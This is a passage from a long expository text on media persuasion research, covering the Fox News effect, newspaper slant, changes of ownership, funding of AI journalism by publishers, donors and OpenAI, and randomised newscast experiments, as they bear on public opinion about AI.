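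The effect was smaller where viewers had more channels to choose from. Ten extra channels reduced it by 0.13 to 0.19 points. It was also smaller in Republican districts, perhaps because fewer people there were left to convince.

Some of the gain came from people who would otherwise not have voted. In the comparison within counties, Fox News raised the number of votes cast by 1.8%. In the comparison within districts, the increase was only 0.5%, which could be due to chance. The increase was concentrated in Democratic districts, so DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that the channel mainly brought out conservatives there who had not been voting.

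Fox News also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it paid almost no attention to most Senate races. In the two months before the election, hosts and guests on two of its main talk shows mentioned the New York candidates, Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio, 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Yet the effect in New York was not clearly larger than elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kaplan infer that viewers had moved to the right in general, not just warmed to particular candidates. They could not tell whether viewers were responding to how Fox News described events or to agenda-setting, since the channel may have given more time to subjects that favour Republicans, such as national security.

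### The persuasion rate

The half-point gain understates Fox News's effect on its viewers, because most people in towns that had the channel did not watch it. The persuasion rate accounts for the size of the audience. It is the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who were exposed to it and not already convinced.

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 adults, everybody votes, and both split 500 to 500 between Republicans and Democrats. One gets a new channel, and 100 people start watching it. Half of those viewers already vote Republican, so 50 are left to persuade. If the Republicans then win 505 votes there, the channel has persuaded 5 of the 50, and the persuasion rate is 10%.

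Real towns also have non-voters, and some people in towns without Fox News on cable watch it by satellite. Let *r* and *d* be the shares of adults who would vote Republican and Democratic without the channel, *e* the share who watch it and *f* the persuasion rate. The channel wins over a fraction *f* of the Democrats who watch, so the Democratic vote falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *ef*). It brings out the same fraction of the non-voters who watch, so turnout becomes *t* = *r* + *d* + (1 − *r* − *d*)*ef*. The Republican share of the two-party vote is therefore

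*v* = 1 − *d*(1 − *ef*) / *t*

Writing this once for a town with Fox News on cable (T) and once for a town without it (C), and subtracting, gives

*v*T − *v*C = *f* × (*e*T − *e*C) × *d* / (*t*C × *t*T)

and so

*f* = (*v*T − *v*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × (*t*C × *t*T) / *d*

In the simple example everybody votes, so the formula gives 0.005 / 0.1 × 1 / 0.5, which is again 10%.

In the study, turnout was 56% and Democrats made up 30.6% of adults, so the last factor is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.306, or 1.024. The comparison within districts gives a vote gain of 0.0042. Having Fox News on cable increased its audience by 12.7% of adults, by the broader of two measures. The persuasion rate is then 1.024 × 0.0042 / 0.127, or 3.4%. For every 1,000 adults, the channel gained 127 viewers, about 95 of whom were not already Republican voters. It persuaded about three of those 95, roughly one Democrat who switched to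 the Republicans and two non-voters who turned out.

DellaVigna and Kaplan give a range of 3 to 28% because they had two estimates of the vote gain and two measures of the audience:

| | Broad audience | Narrow audience |
|---|---|---|
| Towns in the same district | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Towns in the same county | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The broad audience consists of people who told a survey company that they had watched the channel in the past week. The narrow audience consists of people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour of it. In the towns where the company used both methods, 16.6% of people counted as Fox News viewers by the broad measure and 3.5% by the narrow one. Both columns are based on the same changed votes, but the narrow measure divides them among fewer viewers, so each viewer seems easier to persuade. The narrow measure would exclude somebody who watched for twenty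 minutes every evening, while the broad one includes people who saw very little.

The 2006 working paper version of DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* gave 3 to 8% as its main result. DellaVigna and Kaplan thought the diaries understated the real audience, so they used the broad audience measure and reported 11 to 28% only in a paragraph on robustness. In 2007 they put both ranges in the abstract, although the evidence had hardly changed. Citing "up to 28%" means choosing both the narrow audience measure and the larger estimate of the vote gain.

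The broad figures are also less direct than they look. DellaVigna and Kaplan could estimate only how much cable access increased the narrow audience in these towns, so they multiplied that increase by 3.43, the ratio of CNN's broad audience to its narrow one. Using Fox News's own ratio, about 4.7, would lower the range from 3.4–8.3% to about 2.4–5.9%. DellaVigna and Kaplan also assumed that Republicans were no more likely than others to watch. If Republicans were more likely to watch, fewer viewers were open to persuasion, and the true rate was higher.

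A persuasion rate is also only as reliable as the comparison used to calculate it. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a rate of 14% from a 2003 survey in which 33% of Fox News viewers, compared with 22% of the whole sample, wrongly believed that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But people who already believed this may have preferred Fox News.

### Temporary learning or lasting persuasion

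DellaVigna and Kaplan offer two explanations for why Fox News persuaded viewers. In the first, viewers reason well but do not yet know how slanted the channel is. When it praises Bush, they cannot tell how much of the praise he has earned and how much comes from the slant, so they give him some of the credit. In the second, viewers never allow enough for the slant, even after they have had plenty of time to notice it.

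A model in the working paper shows the difference. In a simplified version, a channel might rate every Republican 10 points too high when the candidates it covers are equally good. A viewer at first expects the channel to be neutral, but is as unsure about its slant as about the quality of the candidates. After one report, she attributes 5 of the 10 points to slant and 5 to the Republican's quality. After nine such reports, she attributes 9 points to slant and 1 to the latest Republican's quality, and eventually she attributes all 10 to slant. A viewer of the second kind might subtract only 70% of the slant she has detected, so however long she watches, she will credit every Republican with at least 3 points he has not earned.

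The first account therefore predicts that the effect will fade, but it did not clearly do so. Between 2000 and 2004, towns that already had Fox News in 2000 moved a further 0.2 points towards the Republicans, a change too small to distinguish from zero. DellaVigna and Kaplan also argue that the channel's leanings should have been clear by 2000. In the working paper they judged lasting persuasion the better explanation, and in 2007 they presented both explanations as plausible.

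The evidence from 2004 is weak on whether the effect lasted or faded. The audience was growing, which could have hidden a fading effect on each viewer. By 2003 more than half of the towns had the channel, including many that had served as the comparison in 2000, and this would have narrowed the gap even if the effect on each viewer had not faded.

Which of the two accounts is right matters for Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia's model. In their basic game, an audience that knows what the people in a newsroom want is safe from manipulation. If viewers keep responding to slant they know about, that protection is much weaker.

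### Channel numbers and later elections

By 2002 the vast majority of cable subscribers could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where its channel number was low with places where it was high. Viewers often start from the popular older channels, which tend to have low numbers, and are more likely to stop at something nearby, so a channel usually gets more viewers at number 25 than at 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox News's number depended partly on when a company added it and what else the company was adding then.

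Moving Fox News one standard deviation (about 14 places) nearer the top of the channel list added 2.5 minutes a week to average viewing, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 points. Such a small average increase could change votes because a few people watched much more, while most households would not have changed their habits. Those few probably lacked strong political attachments, since committed viewers would find their channel wherever it was, and such people may be easier to persuade.

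Martin and Yurukoglu's best check used satellite subscribers, who live in the same places as cable subscribers but have a national channel lineup. If cable companies had given Fox News low channel numbers where people already liked it, satellite subscribers there would also have watched more of it, but they did not. The channel's position was also unrelated to the local vote and political donations in 1996. The result is less secure within counties, where the estimate is similar but its confidence interval includes zero. They found no clear effect for MSNBC, which moved to the left after 2006.

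They also checked the earlier study against better records from the ratings company Nielsen. Nearly 40% of the places that DellaVigna and Kaplan had treated as having no Fox News on cable did have it, and a quarter had had it since 1998. With corrected data, the estimated gain in 2000 fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, which is a reason to prefer the lower end of the published range. The fall is surprising, because counting towns with the channel as towns without it should have hidden part of the effect. At 0.26 points, the Florida calculation still gives about 5,000 votes. The persuasion rates can't be scaled down to match, because the audience estimates relied on the same faulty list.

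Other researchers have largely accepted that Fox News raises Republican vote shares. Widmer, Galletta and Ash (2022) call the evidence extensive. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) uses the network's channel positions to study the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement among Republicans.

Martin and Yurukoglu's much larger figures for later elections need more caution. They estimate that removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The increase reflects a doubling of the channel's audience and its move to the right, which they measured by comparing its language with that of Democratic and Republican members of Congress. But the figures come from a simulation, which assumes that somebody who watches a channel for an hour a week moves about 5% of the way towards its position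 each year, keeps that change the next year, and is never repelled by what she sees. Small errors in these assumptions, which the estimate of 0.3 points does not depend on, build up over a decade.

### The slant that wins viewers and the slant that wins votes

Martin and Yurukoglu also used the simulation to estimate which political position would win each channel the most viewers, and which would win one party the most votes. All three cable news channels would have attracted the most viewers close to the centre. CNN and MSNBC were far from the position that would have won the Democrats the most votes. Fox News was close to the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes, and had moved past it by 2008. Beyond that position, moving further right would lose more votes through liberals switching off than it would gain by persuading the viewers who stayed.

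Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a more central Fox News would have gained 5 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, when people watched it for about an hour a week. They do not conclude that the channel put ideology ahead of profit, which the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia test for leading requires of the person who decides. Advertisers may pay more for some audiences than for larger ones, and cable companies, which provided 64% of the channel's revenue in 2015, may pay more for a channel unlike its rivals. The estimate also assumes that the other channels would have stayed the same, although they would probably have responded.

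In their simulation, following and influence can also reinforce each other. Viewers prefer channels near their own views, those channels draw their views closer, and the viewers then like the channels more. Over ten simulated years, this feedback increased a measure of political polarisation by about 2.5%. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed the preference for like-minded news, polarisation hardly rose.

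### A newspaper boycott and surprising endorsements

Fox News is one channel in one country, and a newspaper boycott in England offers a different kind of natural experiment. After a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium killed nearly 100 Liverpool supporters in 1989, The Sun, a British tabloid, wrongly accused Liverpool fans of despicable behavior. People in Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, have boycotted the paper since. According to UnHerd (2019), its daily sales there fell from about 55,000 to 12,000, although these are estimates because the publisher did not release regional figures.

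During the 1990s and 2000s The Sun campaigned fiercely against the European Union and spread myths about it, according to Wyer in *Does Biased Media Coverage Affect Public Opinion?* Merseyside's boycott of the paper began over football, not Europe, so Foos and Bischof could use it to study the campaign in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*. They used three decades of survey data to compare changes in attitudes to leaving the EU in Merseyside with changes elsewhere. In their preprint they estimated that the boycott reduced hostility to the EU in Merseyside by 8 to 15 percentage points.

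This is a very large effect for the number of readers involved. Merseyside has about 1.1 million adults. If three people read each copy, the 43,000 lost sales represent about 129,000 readers, or 12% of adults. For these readers alone to account for a fall of 8 points, about two thirds of them would have had to think differently about Europe because they stopped reading The Sun. A fall of 15 points would require more people than the paper lost. The effect could have spread beyond them, since readership changes over thirty years and former readers influence their families and friends. But the figures are so high that something else about Merseyside may explain part of them. The boycott was also a long public quarrel with the newspaper, which may have turned people against causes that The Sun supported.

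Press Gazette also reported that many readers moved to the Daily Mirror, which supported the EU. The study therefore compares reading The Sun with reading its rival, not with reading no newspaper.

Endorsements are a more limited test, because the newspaper openly recommends a candidate. Martin and Yurukoglu cite work by Chiang and Knight, who found that unexpected newspaper endorsements raise the vote for the endorsed candidate. Readers who allow for a newspaper's leanings should respond this way, since they learn more from a conservative paper's support for a Democrat than from its support for another Republican. The finding favours the first account of the Fox News effect, in which viewers reason well and are still learning about the source.

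### What carries over to AI

A similar study of AI would need an outlet with a steady and distinctive view of AI that reached some places years before others, for reasons unrelated to what people there thought of the technology. Cable companies created such differences in access by accident, but an online article about AI is available everywhere on the day it appears.

If Fox News and MSNBC reported on AI differently, researchers might still use channel numbers to test whether people who had Fox News at a low number held different views of AI. But this would measure the effect of everything on the channel, including its coverage of the president, big business and regulation. Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024) studied cable news and opinion on issues such as climate change, immigration and gun control in *Media Slant and Public Policy Views*, but Americans have divided along party lines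 on those issues over two decades.

Fox News could affect Senate races it had ignored because viewers it had moved to the right knew which candidate was the Republican. Moving to the right does not lead as clearly to a particular view of AI, and Fortune has reported that pessimism about AI does not vary by party. General partisan slant may therefore have less effect on opinion about AI than it had on votes. Coverage of AI itself could have a larger effect, because fewer people have settled views on the subject.

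The persuasion rates at least suggest how far one outlet could shift opinion about AI. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, which left 63% who might still be persuaded. If one alarming outlet had reached every adult in the country, it would have raised the concerned share by about 2 points at a persuasion rate of 3.4%, or about 5 points at 8.3%. The share actually rose 15 points by 2026, which would require a rate of about 24%, near the top of the published range. A single outlet as persuasive as Fox News therefore probably could not have produced the change. Many outlets together might have, particularly if opinions about AI are easier to change than votes.

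Natural experiments of this kind cannot measure the combined effect of all news outlets. Towns without Fox News still had CNN and the network bulletins, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the effect of adding one channel. If nearly every outlet is cautious about AI, every group has been exposed to cautious coverage, so none can serve as a comparison.

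## Studies of what owners and readers do to coverage

DellaVigna and Kaplan measured Fox News's effect on voters, but their design could not show why the channel was conservative. Rupert Murdoch may have wanted a conservative channel, or he may have been meeting demand from conservative viewers. American newspapers' caution about AI raises the same question, since it may come from their owners, editors and reporters or from their readers.

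### Slant from the newsroom and slant from the readers

Economists have modelled both possibilities. In supply models, slant comes from inside the news organisation, because an owner, editor or reporter wants the audience to act in a certain way and will give up money for it. In demand models, readers want the slant, and an organisation that cares only about profit provides it.

In their survey of this work, Gentzkow and colleagues put owners and readers into a single framework. A newspaper commits to a degree of slant, and each reader decides whether it is worth her time. The newspaper earns ρ in advertising for every reader. If the owner has an agenda, she also gains α for every person who acts as she wishes. Slant persuades some readers but makes the reports less useful, so fewer people read them. An owner with a large α and a small ρ therefore slants the news, and she slants it less as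 advertising becomes more valuable. Even an owner who cares nothing about money stops short of complete slant, because nobody reads a newspaper that would print the same thing whatever happened.

In demand models, α can be zero. In some, readers favour a like-minded newspaper because they judge its accuracy by whether its reports fit what they already believe. Someone who is sure that AI is destroying jobs may take a story about stable employment as a sign that the reporter was misled by company publicity. A newspaper that wants to seem reliable therefore has a reason to leave the story out.

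Slant rarely requires a false statement. Gentzkow and colleagues compare three reports of a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003. Only Fox News mentioned that American troops had captured eight Iraqis, only the New York Times described the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera reported that the bodies in the hospital were civilians. All three details could be true. They think this kind of selection plays a large part in media bias, although they know of no systematic evidence on how common it is compared with outright distortion.

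Supply and demand models make different predictions about ownership. If owners decide coverage, newspapers with the same owner should resemble one another wherever they are sold, and a newspaper should change under a new owner. If readers decide it, one owner's newspapers should differ as much as their towns do, and a new owner should change little.

### American newspapers in 2005

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested these predictions on 429 American daily newspapers. To avoid relying on their own judgement of each article, they measured slant using the language of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called one tax the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked the 1,000 phrases that best separated the parties and counted them in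 each newspaper's news pages, leaving out opinion articles and Associated Press stories where they could.

For each phrase *p* they first estimated how its frequency *f* in a politician's speech rises or falls with *y*, the share of the vote that George W. Bush won in the politician's district or state in 2004:

*f*ₚ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ × *y*

They then found the value of *y* that best fitted each newspaper's own frequencies:

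*y* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Suppose members of Congress use "death tax" −2 + 10*y* times in every 1,000 phrases and "estate tax" 10 − 10*y* times, where *y* is Bush's share of the vote in their district. A newspaper that uses them 2 and 6 times scores (10 × 4 + (−10) × (−4)) / 200 = 0.4. Its use of the two phrases matches that of a member whose district voted 40% for Bush.

The measure is noisy. Among members of Congress, whose districts' votes are known, its correlation with the true value was 0.61, so politics accounted for only about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in the scores. Its correlation with readers' ratings of newspapers was 0.40.

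Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers prefer like-minded news. Within one metropolitan area, newspapers that used more Republican language sold relatively better in postal districts where a larger share of political donors gave to Republicans. They estimate that a newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit, although this figure is imprecise. The average newspaper was very close to its most profitable slant, at 0.473 against an optimum of 0.460. If American journalists as a group had pulled the news away from what readers wanted, the average newspaper should have been further from that optimum.

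The politics of a newspaper's market explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant. To check whether newspapers had instead shaped their towns' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the estimate using only the part of local politics predicted by church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to have determined. The result barely changed.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners explained about 4% of the variation in newspapers' slant, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner used similar language, but mostly because owners tend to buy newspapers in the same region. After allowing for the state and the local vote, the correlation between one newspaper's slant and that of the others in its group fell from 0.29 to 0.09. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either. In three important sales between 2000 and 2005, the newspapers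 did not clearly move towards the average slant of their new group.

They also doubt that reporters are the source of slant. Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose staff live far from their readers, matched the home market's politics about as much as other stories did. Their rough calculation supposes that serving its reporters' tastes would lower a newspaper's profit by 18%, and that the pay of reporters and editors comes to about 10% of profit. Journalists willing to write what readers want would then have to cost 180% more than the local ones before the owner would accept the reporters' slant. Baron's argument that owners let reporters exaggerate in return for lower pay therefore looks weak, at least for partisan slant.

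The percentages understate both influences. If 63% of the variation is noise, readers account for more than half of the real variation and owners for about a tenth. The estimate for owners is also uncertain, and they could account for 13% of the measured variation, or about a third of the real variation. Gentzkow and Shapiro can rule out that owners matter as much as readers, but not that owners have some influence.

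Similar forces seem to have shaped American newspapers in the early 20th century. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, found that households preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and that newspapers catered to this preference but also tried to differ from their competitors.

The method would be hard to apply to worry about AI, because it relies on readers in different places wanting different coverage, and pessimism about AI does not seem to follow party lines.

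### When an outlet changes hands

When a newspaper is sold, its owner changes but its readers stay roughly the same, so studies of sales can help separate the influence of the two. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, examined Murdoch's purchase of the Wall Street Journal in August 2007. They classified every weekday front-page story and editorial in the Journal and the New York Times over 27 months by whether it dealt with politics. Events such as the 2008 election affected both newspapers, so Archer and Clinton attributed only the change in the gap between the papers' political coverage to the sale.

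Before the sale, 30% of the Journal's front-page stories were political, compared with 60% of the Times's. Afterwards the figures were 47% and 67%, so the gap shrank by about a third. The Journal also became more likely to put political stories on the upper half of the page. The change remained when Archer and Clinton removed every story that mentioned the presidential candidates, so the campaign does not explain it. USA Today and the Washington Post did not change in the same way.

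About 80% of editorials at both newspapers were already about politics, and the Journal's share changed little relative to the Times's. But Archer and Clinton measured only how much politics the Journal printed, and another study they cite found that its editorials became more hostile to Democrats. They also cannot tell why the Journal changed under Murdoch, who may have preferred politics or thought it would sell. The Journal's circulation held steady from 2007 to 2008 while the Times's fell by 3.6%, so the new front page does not seem to have driven readers away.

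Even reporters can find it hard to see an owner's influence. Archer and Clinton describe Daniel Chomsky's analysis of letters from Arthur Hays Sulzberger, who owned and published the New York Times. Between 1956 and 1962 Sulzberger sent his top editor 156 suggestions for stories, and the editor sometimes passed on Sulzberger's memos as his own.

In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) studied 14 local television stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a company known for conservative programming, bought in September 2017. Ten of the stations produced their own news. Martin and McCrain used transcripts from 743 stations, divided into 7.4 million short segments, to compare changes in coverage at the purchased stations with changes at competing stations in the same towns.

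The stations Sinclair bought increased the share of time they gave to national politics by three percentage points, or about a quarter, relative to their competitors, and reduced the share for local politics by about 1.5 points. Their language, which Martin and McCrain scored with a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's method, moved to the right by about one standard deviation across local stations. Before the purchase, these stations had been slightly to the left of their competitors, so the results don't simply reflect Sinclair buying stations that were already conservative.

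After the change, the purchased stations lost about 600 households per programme relative to their competitors, a loss small enough to be due to chance. The data rule out a gain of more than about 700. The stations Sinclair already owned had about 7,000 fewer households than local competitors, a gap of nearly 30% of a typical audience, though some of them may have been unpopular before Sinclair bought them.

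Viewer demand therefore cannot explain the shift, but ideology may not explain all of it either. National news can save money, because Sinclair can make a segment about Washington once and show it on every station, while each story about a town council needs a local reporter. Martin and McCrain found that the stations increased coverage of scandals around President Trump about as much as coverage of foreign policy. That would be odd for an owner who only wanted to help Republicans, but it makes sense for one who wanted to save money. In the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model, an owner who puts profit first may influence viewers but does not lead them.

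Other researchers have since looked for effects on the audience. *The Effect of Media on House Elections in the US* summarises findings that Sinclair's presence lowered approval of Democratic presidents and moved election results to the right.

### Why the two sets of results clash

Murdoch and Sinclair changed their outlets within months of buying them, which seems to conflict with the finding that owners hardly matter to newspapers' slant. One reason is that Gentzkow and Shapiro left out the places where an owner's effect would be easiest to see. They excluded the Wall Street Journal because it has no local market. They also excluded Associated Press stories, to measure what each newsroom wrote itself, but Sinclair changed its stations partly by sending them all the same material.

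They also estimated how much owners matter on average. A group that lets each newspaper tailor its coverage to its own town adds nothing to that average, and most groups in 2005 may have done so. Researchers study sales to Murdoch and Sinclair because these owners are known for changing the outlets they buy, so their effects on coverage are probably larger than a typical owner's.

The losses from ignoring the audience also differed. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that moving a newspaper's slant by one standard deviation would cost it 18% of its profit. Sinclair's stations moved by about one standard deviation of the slant among local stations and lost perhaps 2.5% of their viewers in the first months. As Martin and McCrain point out, people also watch local news for the weather and sport, and they may put up with politics they dislike. The two standard deviations are not directly comparable,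 and the audience losses at Sinclair's older stations suggest that the decline may grow.

Both sets of results can be right. Most outlets probably suit their audiences on broad partisan questions, while an owner can change coverage where sharing material saves money, where the audience will tolerate it, or where she has a particular interest. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge the last exception, citing Gilens and Hertzman's finding that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. AI is more like that law than like the estate tax, because many news companies now gain or lose money depending on how governments and courts treat AI companies.

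No published study appears to have tested whether publishers cover AI differently because of their lawsuits against AI companies, their licensing deals, their owners' investments or the grants they receive. The existing evidence is documentary and shows who pays whom.

### Lawsuits and licensing deals

Several large publishers, including the New York Times, USA Today Co. and CNN, have sued AI companies for using their articles without permission, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Others have sold permission, and the same list has more than 40 such deals. The largest, between OpenAI and Wall Street Journal publisher News Corp, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Some publishers do both. The Times is suing OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism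 Review.

These interests belong to owners and chief executives, who sign the contracts and pay the lawyers. A publisher in court gains if the public comes to see AI companies as thieves. A publisher with a licence gains if its customer prospers and renews, although it also wants the public to think journalism is worth paying for. Reporters have no direct stake in the lawsuits or licences, but they know which companies are paying their employer or are in court with it, and some fear AI will take their jobs.

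Some publishers tell readers about their deals with AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) ends with a note that OpenAI licenses part of Axios's archive and helps to pay for its expansion into several cities, and that "Axios has editorial independence". The Indian Express Group, which signed with OpenAI in September 2026, also keeps full editorial control, according to the marketing agency Foundation. Such statements describe the contract, but they cannot rule out that an editor has become a little more reluctant to run a weak story about a partner, which could happen without any contract term requiring it.

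An AI company would find it expensive to buy silence about a scandal. Prat and Strömberg (2011), in *The Political Economy of Mass Media*, describe a model in which a politician pays outlets to suppress a damaging story. If all the others keep quiet, an outlet that publishes gets the whole audience, so the politician must pay each outlet as much as it would earn by publishing alone. If that is $1 million, silencing two outlets costs $2 million and silencing twenty costs $20 million. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company, and publishers that are already suing it would be especially hard to buy off. But competition protects only stories that a rival can break. It would not stop a newspaper with an AI licensing deal from opening its AI stories with medical uses a little more often than with lost jobs, because that gives rivals no scoop to print.

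Researchers could use the dates of the deals to look for such changes. Following Archer and Clinton's approach to the Journal, they could compare each publisher's stories about OpenAI before and after its contract with those of a publisher that had none. It would be hard to attribute any change to the contract, because publishers that signed may already have been friendlier to AI or may have been reconsidering their coverage at the time.

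### Owners with technology investments

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Washington Post. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, reported that the newspaper had run several editorials on matters in which Bezos had an interest without disclosing that interest. Kennedy, in *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos’ conflicts*, lists three. One supported the military's plan to build nuclear reactors, another urged the city of Washington to approve self-driving cars, and the third praised President Trump's new White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated.

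Two of the three editorials relate to AI. Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy, which is developing small reactors to power data centres. Its self-driving subsidiary Zoox had announced plans for Washington three weeks before the editorial, according to Common Dreams. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the Post's editorial page, said she had always insisted on disclosure and called the omission concerning, "whether out of negligence or worse". Bezos himself had acknowledged in writing that his other interests could look like conflicts and made him a less than ideal owner. The newspaper added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial after a journalism professor pointed out the omission, and Kennedy notes that its reporters still routinely disclose Bezos's interests.

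So the failure was by the editors of the opinion page, who speak for the newspaper, not by the newsroom. It is not evidence that Bezos asked for the editorials, since an editorial page that favours lighter regulation might have supported self-driving cars anyway. But readers could not weigh that possibility without knowing what he stood to gain.

### Grants for AI reporters

Other money goes directly to reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays people early in their careers stipends of up to $50,000 to work in newsrooms for nine months, according to the Tarbell Fellowship's notice. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the center's fellows had worked at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The center's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI, and Coefficient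 Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofit organisations that criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI did not dispute the reporting but complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. NBC added a note about the connection between the reporter's funding and the institute only after that complaint.

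Critics say that newsrooms which accept fellows take free labour from one side of an argument. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* traces the money to donors close to effective altruism, but acknowledges that host outlets check the fellows' stories like any others. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center, replied that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. Tani thinks editors should be more cautious about such arrangements, but notes that some fellows have written favourably about AI and some have criticised Anthropic, which critics associate with the safety movement.

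These replies deal with what the fellows write, and Tani's examples support them. But a grant can matter even if nobody interferes in a story. If it pays for an AI reporter the newsroom could not otherwise afford, the newsroom prints more about AI, which could produce agenda-setting even if every article were balanced. Funders can also influence the choice of subject. The Pulitzer Center, which supports its own AI fellows, emphasises AI's effects on marginalised communities, according to the Reporters Committee, which offers the fellows legal help.

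David Sacks has charged that donors manufactured distrust of AI. Tani's report supports one part of that charge, since it shows that donors who worry about AI pay for some of the reporting on it. It doesn't show that the reporting made anyone more distrustful, or that outlets would have ignored the same stories without the money. Comparing the number and tone of AI stories at host newsrooms before, during and after a fellow's placement would at least show whether the fellow changes the coverage.

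### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, which complained to NBC, is also the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, according to Tofel (2026) in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. He reports that it has distributed $25 million in cash to newsrooms over a few years. Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and discloses that two organisations that pass on the money have been his clients. He does not object to what newsrooms are doing with the money, but he urges them to be clear-eyed about its source.

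Most of this money goes to the business and technical staff. In 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million and $3 million in technology credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local nonprofit newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft also fund a programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that each participating newsroom would get $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years to help make local news financially sustainable. ProPublica and the Boston Globe's publisher joined in 2025, according to the Lenfest Institute (2025).

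Tom Rubin of OpenAI told Axios that the company supports these partnerships because "they demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". That is a reasonable motive for a charitable grant, and it also gives OpenAI an interest in newsrooms having good experiences with AI. An editor who has watched a tool translate articles or search public records may write about AI with more knowledge, more sympathy or both, and a reader could not easily tell which. A publisher may also receive money from both sides. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reported that Vox Media licenses its work to OpenAI, and Vox Media's site The Verge has hosted Tarbell fellows.

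In April 2026 OpenAI bought the news programme TBPN, a live technology talk show that streams for three hours every weekday. OpenAI (2026) promised that the hosts would still choose their guests and make their own editorial decisions. The same announcement said that the hosts' team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and it placed the show under Chris Lehane, whom The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026) identifies as the company's chief global affairs officer.

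Viewers know about the purchase because the hosts announced it on air. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that one of them, John Coogan, said the show's independence was safe because it is live and "we don't need to run anything through anyone". His argument addresses censorship of a particular broadcast, but not the incentives of hosts who cover their own employer and help to market its products.

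The purchase is close to the extreme case in Gentzkow and colleagues' framework. TBPN expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, while investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so ρ hardly matters to the owner, and any gain from changing what people think of AI could easily outweigh the advertising revenue. The framework still predicts limits, since a show that became an advertisement would lose the people OpenAI wants to reach. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepted that the conflict of interest was a valid concern but argued that quality could survive under an owner who invested in it. It considered OpenAI's new position near where opinions form more significant.

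PPC Land relays a critic's view that TBPN's audience matters because it includes powerful people in technology, not because it is large. Any effect on wider opinion would have to pass through those viewers. PPC Land also describes TBPN as a show that never asked hard questions, even before OpenAI bought it. If so, a comparison of its treatment of OpenAI before and after April 2026 might find little change, because the show already suited OpenAI.

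## Controlled experiments: news assigned at random

An owner, a contract or a grant may change what an outlet prints without changing what anyone thinks. Researchers can test whether news changes people's minds by randomly assigning them to see different news. Apart from the news they see, the groups then differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the news caused the difference.

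### Altered newscasts

In 1980 and 1981, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder paid a few dozen residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch edited recordings that looked like the previous evening's network news on several consecutive days. In the first experiment, the researchers added stories about weaknesses in American defence to one group's bulletins and kept such stories out of the other group's. Viewers ranked the country's problems before the first bulletin and again the day after the last one. Defence rose from sixth place to second among viewers who saw the added stories, and did not rise among the rest.

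This shows the news influencing viewers' priorities, a direction of influence that the comparison of voters and newspapers in Chapel Hill could not establish. In the second experiment, extra stories raised concern about defence and pollution but not about inflation, which viewers already considered very serious. Viewers also judged the president more by his record on whichever problem their bulletins had stressed. A month of stories about AI and jobs might therefore change how people judge a politician, even if it did not change their opinion of AI. But participants watched every bulletin in a university room, so they gave the news more attention than most viewers do at home.

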